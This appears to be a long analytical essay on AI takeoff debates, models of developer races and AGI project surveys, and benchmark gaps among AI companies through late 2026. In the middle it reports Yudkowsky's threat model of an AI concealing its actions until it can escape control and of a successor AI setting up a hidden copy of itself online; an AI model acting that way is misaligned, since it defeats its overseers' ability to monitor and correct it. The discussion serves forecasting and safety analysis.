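The reviewer thought Hanson had clearly won the argument about sharing. AI designs had converged on neural networks, and mostly on one kind, the transformer. People routinely reused what one network had learned in another, for instance by adapting a language model to handle images. An improvement to the transformer could help with speech, text and images at once.

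The reviewer also agreed with Hanson about hardware. People usually date the deep-learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that succeeded mainly because graphics chips let its makers train a far larger network in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, which would have baffled anyone who had believed that a 2008 desktop was enough.

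Yudkowsky did better on other points, and the reviewer counted two of Hanson's views against him. Hanson had put some hope in Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a huge database by hand, while Yudkowsky had dismissed almost all of it as bogus. Hanson had also thought that scanned and simulated human brains were slightly more likely than not to arrive before programmed AI.

Hanson valued accumulated human knowledge much more highly than Yudkowsky did, and the reviewer found evidence for each side. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. But GPT-4 learned from an enormous quantity of human writing.

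Commenters disputed several of these verdicts. Two would have decided the point about shared knowledge in Yudkowsky's favor. One said that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse nothing, and the other thought that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's outputs. Others cited research in which averaging the parameters of two networks combined their abilities, though one of these commenters agreed that the method usually works only when the networks began their training together.

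The disagreement matters less for the number of leading developers than it might seem, because a company can catch up without reading the inside of a rival's model. It can learn how the rival trained the model and train its own, or it can use distillation. Even if the commenters are right about what passes between machines, companies can still learn each other's methods, as they have since.

The commenters also disagreed about how much hardware mattered. One asked whether researchers in 2008 would have been helped more by modern chips or by the paper that introduced the transformer, and thought they would have got quite far with the paper alone. Another pointed out that running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and that a capable one could already run on a laptop. The reviewer answered that the small models were much worse than the large ones, and that being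 unable to learn on a laptop was a significant defect.

Some commenters objected to the scoring itself. One doubted that Hanson's view had allowed for deep learning at all, since he expected separate skills to need a great deal of hand-built knowledge. Another wanted to wait until closer to the intelligence explosion, if there is one, before judging most questions.

That caution is reasonable for the speed of takeoff, because events up to 2023 provide little evidence about it. It is less persuasive for the sharing of improvements between projects, because Yudkowsky based his argument on the state of the field at the time. He wrote that improvements would stay with the project that made them if takeoff happened in a world like that of 2008, where every AGI project had a design incompatible with the rest. That condition no longer held once most developers had adopted the same basic design,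 regardless of what happens during takeoff.

### A small group against the world

In a 2014 guest note for Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano raised an objection that doesn't depend on a theory of how minds work. He observed that new technologies usually spread across the whole world, or at least across a country or an alliance in wartime. He argued that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. The group will also usually earn more by selling or leasing the technology than by keeping it, because a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Grace added that a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to hoard it in order to seize power.

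Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

A ten-thousandfold gain takes a little over 13 doublings. If the rest of the world works at the follower's level, the team therefore needs a lead of about 13 years when capability doubles every year, 13 months when it doubles every month, and six months when it doubles every two weeks. The two-month leads in the table fall far short, even in the fastest case. A larger developer needs a shorter lead. One with $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain, or fewer than seven doublings, so the argument is much weaker against a giant company or a state than against a small team in a basement.

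A reader in the same discussion thought Christiano's requirement was too strict, for three reasons. A project doesn't need to outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere. It might steal wealth faster than the rest of the world creates it. And some kinds of singleton, such as one that only prevents ruthless competition from eroding everything people value, would need much less power than the phrase "world domination" suggests.

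Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a newly rich company was more likely to lose its assets to someone else's army than to steal the rest of the world's assets. He wasn't sure what the limited singleton would mean.

He did see one realistic way for a small group to win, through a sudden change in which resources were valuable. If the ability to do AI research became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could suddenly hold 90 percent. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress would probably produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. They disagreed mainly about how likely such fast progress was.

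In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) explained why he thought a small lead was unlikely to decide the outcome. He argued that many actors would share in a continuous acceleration, rather than one small group making a breakthrough. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so someone usually builds it first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would already transform the economy and make armies far stronger. Whoever built the incredibly powerful AI would therefore face rivals who already had something nearly as good.

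Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth, and everyone would notice it.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the usual political and economic competition among many parties would mostly decide the outcome of a slow takeoff, although large governments and perhaps the biggest companies would have more influence. In a fast takeoff, whoever had the first AI would have complete control. Kokotajlo disputed the claim about slow takeoffs in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019).

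Christiano explained the sudden leap from chimpanzees to humans by arguing that evolution had never been selecting for science or technology, so large gains in both remained easy to make until humans happened upon them. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department, then sees sales jump overnight when it starts one. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for useful improvements, so Christiano expected them to miss few such gains. He also didn't expect self-improvement to begin suddenly, because an AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before one that was great at it.

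Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay at length online. Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has forerunners, but denied that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. He noted that the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction had been only slightly smaller an hour earlier, when it could not sustain one. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. He also could not think of a cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

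Yudkowsky thought this applied especially to an AI that wanted to escape human control. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything. Regulation could also keep weaker systems from showing up in economic statistics, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months. He expected world output to grow about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

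If there are thresholds like these, the table of doublings understates how much a lead can matter. A developer two months ahead, with an AI only slightly better than its rivals', might cross a threshold before they did. The lead would then matter because its AI could do new things in those two months, even if the systems were almost the same by most measures.

By 2021, even Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the basement scenario, could imagine the decisive step happening inside a large company. As one possibility among many, he sketched a takeoff in which an AI that DeepMind is using internally helps to build smaller AIs, and its successor then starts to rebuild itself. The excited staff give the successor ten times as much computing power, and it sets up a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet.

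Neither man persuaded the other. Christiano argued against a fast takeoff but still gave it about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

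## Did anyone expect a field of competing developers?

Many people, including Hanson and Christiano, did not expect a single builder like the basement team or the Omegas. Researchers surveyed in 2009 and 2011 could imagine several kinds of first builder, and some of the writers most worried about one project taking over the world assumed that many projects would race to be first. But very few people described companies selling similar AI products to the public for years before any of them reached AGI.

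### Who would get there first?

In March 2009, people trying to build general AI met in Washington, D.C. for the AGI-09 conference. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 of them. Eleven worked or studied at universities, and only two were researchers at major corporations.

The survey named three possible builders: an open-source project, the US military, and a private company focused on profit. Respondents estimated how probable a bad outcome for humanity would be depending on which of them built the first AI to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. They were not asked which builder was most likely to succeed. Only four people gave the same answer for all three builders, so most thought it mattered who came first. According to AI Impacts' summary of the results, *AGI-09 Survey*, they disagreed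 about which builder was the most dangerous.

The answers about money give a better idea of what sort of field these researchers expected. The survey asked how much sooner human-level AI would arrive if AGI research received $100 billion a year (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error). Most respondents said only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, and several feared that so much money would slow the work by turning scholars into administrators. Several wanted modest grants for many groups instead of a "Manhattan Project" that followed one approach. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents stood to gain most from the funding. A field of many small groups would have suited the respondents, but they did not expect spending to determine who built human-level AI first.

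In January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, asked participants at its own conference on machine intelligence who would first build human-level machine intelligence. The form defined this as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Participants gave a probability for each type of organisation: industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other". *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported 35 responses, a response rate of about 41 percent.

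Industry, academia and the military drew the most support, with no statistically significant difference between them. Small groups and open-source projects generally drew lower estimates. Answers did not differ significantly by respondents' field. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that the participants, who had a strong interest in the subject, thought a large organisation more likely to succeed than a small project. The participants held this view five months before Yudkowsky described his basement team to an audience in New York.

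The poll doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The report describes it as informal and warns that the participants selected themselves, and that some came in groups that probably shared opinions. With only 35 responses, the poll could easily have missed a moderate preference for industry. The question was also about who would finish first, so someone who favoured industry might have pictured ten similar companies or one company years ahead of everyone. The report adds that a breakthrough in industry or academia would presumably become a state-controlled project if it looked strategically important, as Bostrom argued at greater length three years later.

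### A race with one winner

Bostrom also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which assumes that several teams are competing and models mathematically how much safety they would sacrifice to finish first.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

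A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, teams have similar capabilities, so dropping precautions can easily decide the race.

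Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They thought real teams might reach one gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and sets its safety level at *s*. To overtake, the second team must set its own level at *s* − Δ or lower. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can ignore its rival if it keeps *s* at or below that level. With full enmity and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster follows four times out of five. If the gap is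 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

In a second version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take greater risks. In a third, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this version, every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1.

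The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all three versions. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, and with five teams each expects to win less often than with fewer. When all capabilities are known, adding teams tends to narrow the gap in capability between the top two.

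The one exception is that extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that situation, and five teams are seldom all weak.

The authors were more surprised by the effect of information. In their model, it is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for them to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on μ and enmity. The authors mostly suggested reducing enmity and the number of teams, for instance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

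A year later, Bostrom published his long argument for a single winner. The two views were consistent, because in the model the first powerful AI ends the race, however many teams are competing. The teams sell nothing before the race ends, so they have no customers to lose. Each team's capability is independent of the others', so the model leaves out the copying that Hanson had expected would help followers catch up with the leader. The user of the model also chooses the number of teams, so the model doesn't predict how many developers there would be.

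### Seventy-two projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research organisation, tried to count the real teams working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 AGI projects, most of them academic or corporate and almost all in the United States or allied countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects.

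Most of that increase came from better searching. The second survey also used a database of start-ups and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. Thirteen of those had stopped by 2020, and 15 new ones had appeared.

The projects fell into three main clusters. The first consisted of companies that worked on safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity. The second consisted of university projects that wanted to advance knowledge and mostly did no work on safety. The third consisted largely of small private companies with various goals and no visible interest in safety. Of all the projects, 39 were based at least partly in private companies, 15 in universities and only three in government. The public record showed no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore expected governments mainly to regulate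 private research.

Not all of the 72 projects were serious contenders. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest looked like one person's hobby. Only four had about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic projects in Lausanne, Switzerland, that aimed to simulate the brain. The survey counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, even if it had since closed. It used size as a rough proxy for the ability to build AGI, which it did not try to measure, and warned that size might be misleading.

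The count also left out much of the work that mattered most. Fitzgerald's team excluded projects that did only deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine individually, and they would have dominated the results. The team left out Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI groups, because it concentrated on AI for particular tasks. They left out Amazon, Apple and Alibaba because they found no AGI projects there. This was a reasonable way to study people who had declared an ambition to build AGI, but it would have missed a company that acquired the skills, staff and computers needed for the frontier without declaring that ambition.

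Fitzgerald and colleagues described the projects they found as a partly cooperating community, "not competing against each other as is often assumed in the literature". Many projects shared staff, parent organisations or research, and DeepMind and OpenAI were working together on safety. The phrase "often assumed" is good evidence that, by 2020, writers on AGI commonly expected competition. Fitzgerald and colleagues were less sure that it had arrived, though they noted that many of the newly found companies kept their code private, which might be a sign of a more competitive field.

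### The teams just behind

Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020), written for AI Impacts in March 2020, focused more on how far apart developers were than on how many there were. She observed that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams were "close behind" and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources.

She gave several reasons why methods would continue to spread. Machine-learning researchers expected one another to publish, so a company that became secretive might find it harder to hire them. She also doubted that the large organisations could protect their software from a determined and well-funded thief.

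She worried that a very large number of people might become able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe version. She thought this especially likely if safe AGI was much harder to build than unsafe AGI and if organisations could not keep software secret for long. It would also be more likely if progress depended more on software than on computing power, or if the computing power available to individuals grew quickly. These conditions matter because a small team that can copy a result cheaply may still be unable to afford the next one. Her observation about followers was therefore sounder than any conclusion that individuals would soon reach the frontier.

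Bergal wasn't sure that this was a distinct kind of scenario. She had the impression that people concerned about AI risk focused more on a small number of actors with bad incentives, as in an arms race. If she was right, a race among a few developers was by then a familiar idea in her circle, but people neglected the larger number of developers behind them. She did not discuss what any of these developers would sell, or to whom.

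### AI as a business

To compete over many years, companies need a way to pay for their research before it reaches its final goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues used the term "profit-R&D synergy" for cases where long-term work on AGI also earns money in the short term, an idea Baum had introduced in 2017. This idea adds much of what was missing from the 2013 race model, because a developer with useful intermediate products does not have to finish first to survive. In their 2020 survey, however, Fitzgerald and colleagues found only hints of this synergy, and much less than for other kinds of AI. Forty-five of the 72 projects belonged to for-profit companies, but only three of the 72 gave profit as a goal, though Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that more of them were seeking it.

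In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) objected to imagining advanced AI as one mind with its own goals. He pointed out that people mostly used AI as a set of services, such as translation, image recognition and internet search, and that cloud-computing companies already advertised "AI as a service" to other businesses. He expected these services to expand until they covered nearly every task, including developing new services, and called the result comprehensive AI services.

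This could produce an intelligence explosion without a machine that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as choosing a network's design, running experiments and testing the product. If AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can take over these too, and each one it speeds up helps developers automate the next. The feedback loop is much like Yudkowsky's, but it runs through an industry's tools and laboratories instead of inside a single program. A translation system, for example, would not need to improve itself, because separate development systems would build its successor.

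Drexler also questioned a step in the argument for a single winner. Bostrom had listed several "superpowers" that an AI might have, such as exceptional skill at hacking, strategy or technological research. By his definition, an AI has a superpower only if it far exceeds the rest of civilisation combined in that area, so no two AIs can have the same one at once. Drexler proposed a separate word, "supercapabilities", for abilities that are enormous by present standards. A future AI might be a far better hacker than any human and still face a dozen equally good AIs. Anyone claiming that it would dominate them would need a further argument about the gap between developers.

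Drexler expected research capacity to be spread widely and found it hard to imagine one system with more AI capability than the rest of the world. In 2019, many independent groups, mainly at companies and universities, were doing the most advanced work. He thought this could continue even with automation, but he didn't predict that it would. He thought automation would probably favour companies with their own tools and large computing resources, and if those tools improved quickly enough, one company might pull far ahead.

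OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. Drexler's retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, says that the report's general picture of how AI development would be organised still fits quite well, although language models turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a more critical retrospective from around the same time, objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many tasks. The critic had got the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, but allowed that Drexler might not have meant this.

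The omission affects what kind of competition a reader would expect. If each task needs its own model, one company can specialise in translation and another in medical images, and they may hardly compete. But if one expensive model can do both jobs, the few companies that can afford one will sell similar products to the same customers. Drexler foresaw the customers and the many suppliers, but wrote much less about this direct rivalry between general-purpose systems.

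Hanson's 2008 description of an AI industry came at least as close. He and Drexler are the two who clearly had commercial development in mind, and Hanson was more confident that no developer would get far ahead. Unlike Kokotajlo in 2021, neither wrote a year-by-year account of how such an industry might grow.

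## How closely matched are the developers now?

Hanson described an industry of similar AI developers in 2008, but for years afterwards one laboratory at a time seemed to be well ahead. In the mid-2010s it was DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the picture on the screen. In March 2016, three months after OpenAI was founded, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Many experts had expected such a win to take another decade.

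Nobody ranked the laboratories of those years on a common scale, so it is hard to say how large DeepMind's lead was. Others could follow its work at least in games, the area of its most famous results. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, in October 2017. About seven months later, Facebook released a strong open-source Go program that used the same methods.

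OpenAI took over as the apparent leader with ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Its lead is easier to measure because a common scale appeared in 2023.

### What an Arena score means

Visitors to the website Arena type a question, read answers from two unidentified AI models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 in early 2023 and Google's best scored 1,117.

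Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model's rating is *D* points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

OpenAI's 205-point lead implies that visitors would have preferred its answer about 76 percent of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−205/400))).

By March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in fourth means that Anthropic's model would win about 53 percent of the votes between the two. Roughly a thousand such votes would be needed to distinguish that confidently from an even split.

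| Comparison on Arena | Date | Gap in points | Votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google | Early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
| First over fourth company | March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model | May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model | August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model | March 2026 | 49 | 57% |
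| Best US over best Chinese model | February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best US over best Chinese model | March 2026 | 39 | 56% |

Stanford HAI also gives some of these gaps as percentages, such as 3.4 percent for the 49 points between closed and open-weight models. These percentages mean very little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the 3.4 percent to 2 percent without changing any predicted votes.

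OpenAI held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly took it in March 2024. The gap among the top four models kept narrowing after that, from about 97 points in Stanford HAI's 2025 report to fewer than 25 a year later. The best score rose by 181 points between early 2023 and March 2026, but Google's score rose faster, having started more than 181 points behind OpenAI's.

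Meta did not keep up, despite its money and experience. Its score had hardly moved since early 2025, and at 1,335 it was 168 points behind Anthropic's, almost as far back as the best open-weight model had been in 2023.

### First place in the autumn of 2026

Arena votes mostly reflect how well models answer visitors' ordinary questions, and good models now answer many of those well. Harder tests separate the models better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, combines nine such tests in its Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In one test, a model must change the code of a real software project well enough for the project's maintainers to accept the change. The Elo formula above does not apply to index points.

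Google began the autumn far behind. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google had gone more than seven months without a new closed model above its cheaper Flash class, and its best Flash model scored about 41 on Artificial Analysis' index. Anthropic's leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. On September 30, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, matching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

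Artificial Analysis changed the tests on October 27, which left Argon at 50, some way behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A day later, Google took first place with a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try. It scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Less than three weeks later, in November, Anthropic retook first place with Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists at 65.

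On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index and ranked second overall (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which ranked third with a score of 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

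| Best model's score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | 58 | 57 | 50 | Anthropic |
| October 28 | 58 | 57 | 59 | Google |
| November 18 | 65 | 62 | 61 | Anthropic |

Small differences in the table mean little, because Artificial Analysis sometimes revises a score by a point. By mid-November, it scored Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, was the first model to score above 60. OpenAI reached 62 and Google reached 61 less than three weeks after Anthropic had passed those levels. Neither had matched Fable 5.2's score of 65 by December 8, so Anthropic's lead was at least three weeks and still growing. Even so, it was shorter than any of the gaps in Bostrom's six superpower races except the one month in human spaceflight.

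Anthropic's advantage also depends on how much a customer will pay. Fable 5.2 scores four points higher than Neon on the index but costs about four times as much, $26.54 per task compared with $6.44. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 for about a dollar. Raising Opus 5.5 from its lowest effort setting to its highest increased its score from 35 to 58 and its cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04. That 23-point difference is larger than any gap between the leading companies in the table.

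No company is best at everything, so a buyer who wants help with programming and one who wants help with physics could reasonably disagree about which is ahead. On October 27 Anthropic's models led four of the nine tests and OpenAI's led two, while Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot led one each. Other testers also rank the leaders differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 but judged Astra bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best AI to be worth the most, such as chip design, finance and biology.

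### How far behind are open-weight models?

Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping categories, though people often treat them as the same. Most of the best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, but this was not always true, and some of China's best models are closed.

In May 2023 the best open-weight model on Arena was Vicuna-13B, which university researchers had made by further training a model from Meta. It was 174 points behind GPT-4. By August 2024 several stronger open-weight releases, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had cut the gap to 7 points. Both models being compared were American at that point. The gap widened again as OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 49 points ahead of the best open-weight model, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

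SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found a similar pattern when it scored models relative to the best model of their era, which it set at 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 was within a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released a better model, o1-preview, in September.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. He used another index from Artificial Analysis, designed to put models from different years on one scale.

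| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The figures show no steady trend, and they depend on the day of measurement. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Moonshot itself was closer to the leaders than 64 days suggests. It had been selling access to the model since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the model was 52 days behind.

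All these figures give the age of a capability level that an open-weight model has already reached. Nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to match Fable 5.2.

Other estimates of the lag are higher. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its own index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks written after DeepSeek-R1 came out, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

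If some developers trained on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, their models would probably do better on public tests than on private ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On October 23 it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Opus 5.5 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. Willison noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on the index before. Four days later Artificial Analysis introduced the new version, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the score. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and Kimi fell to 46, widening the gap to 12 points, although neither model had changed.

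That does not prove that Moonshot had tuned its model to the old tests, because the new version also included harder science, where Kimi was weak. Kimi scored 34 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Kimi is strong, but in fewer areas than the October 23 ranking implied.

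The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed in hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in July 2026. In December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open-weight Kimi model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June, a lag of about five months.

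These estimates suggest that the best open-weight models are between two and ten months behind. I give the shortest figures the least weight because they measure the gap at the time of a successful release, and it widens again until the next one.

Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, but very few people could run it at home. Kimi's release page describes it as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory. Other companies can run the model and sell access to it.

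### How far behind are Chinese developers?

DeepSeek-R1 made many people outside the field notice Chinese AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it as an open-weight model on January 20, 2025, and US technology stocks soon lost more than a trillion dollars in value. In February it scored 1,400 on Arena, against 1,405 for OpenAI's o1, a gap so small that the order hardly matters. Stanford HAI also says it briefly matched or passed the best American models.

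The same model was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. The two results are compatible because a model can be months behind the leader but score only a few points lower if the leading score is rising slowly.

China's best model is sometimes a closed one. In March 2026 the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a closed model with 1,464 points, ten more than GLM-5. In mid-November Alibaba, long known for its open-weight Qwen models, launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivaled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

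The independent rankings did not support Alibaba's claim. On December 8, the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis index all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu about the widening gap with the United States. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points. Either Qwen4-Max had scored no higher, or Artificial Analysis had not yet ranked it.

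MiniMax-M4 was 18 points behind Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model had been only 4 points behind the leader, but that figure comes from an older version of the index, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. The change of tests in October alone added 9 points to Kimi's deficit. On the new tests, the gap grew from 12 points in late October to 18 on December 8, as the best American score rose from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47.

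Six weeks is a short time, and one strong Chinese release could reverse much of the change. Google had made up almost as large a deficit within a month. Still, the recent evidence contradicts Stanford HAI's conclusion, based on Arena scores up to March, that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

Chinese companies are also losing their advantage on price. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08 per task, about five times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 57. Chinese companies often charge less per word, but a model that uses many more words to finish a task can still cost more.

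China leads in open-weight models. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, matched a level that closed models had passed 177 days earlier. For Kimi, the best Chinese one, the lag was 93 days, which put China about three months ahead. The United States leads in closed models.

### What the scores miss

Once several models get nearly every question on a test right, their scores no longer show which model is better, and the companies look more evenly matched than they are. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason in September 2026. Harder tests then reveal differences that the old ones hid, which is probably part of what happened to Kimi.

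Faulty questions can also make a close ranking less reliable. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine popular tests, at rates from 2 percent to 42 percent. The chart's label suggests that the 42 percent figure covers only the 50 questions the reviewers' method had marked as most suspicious, so the rate for that whole test is probably lower.

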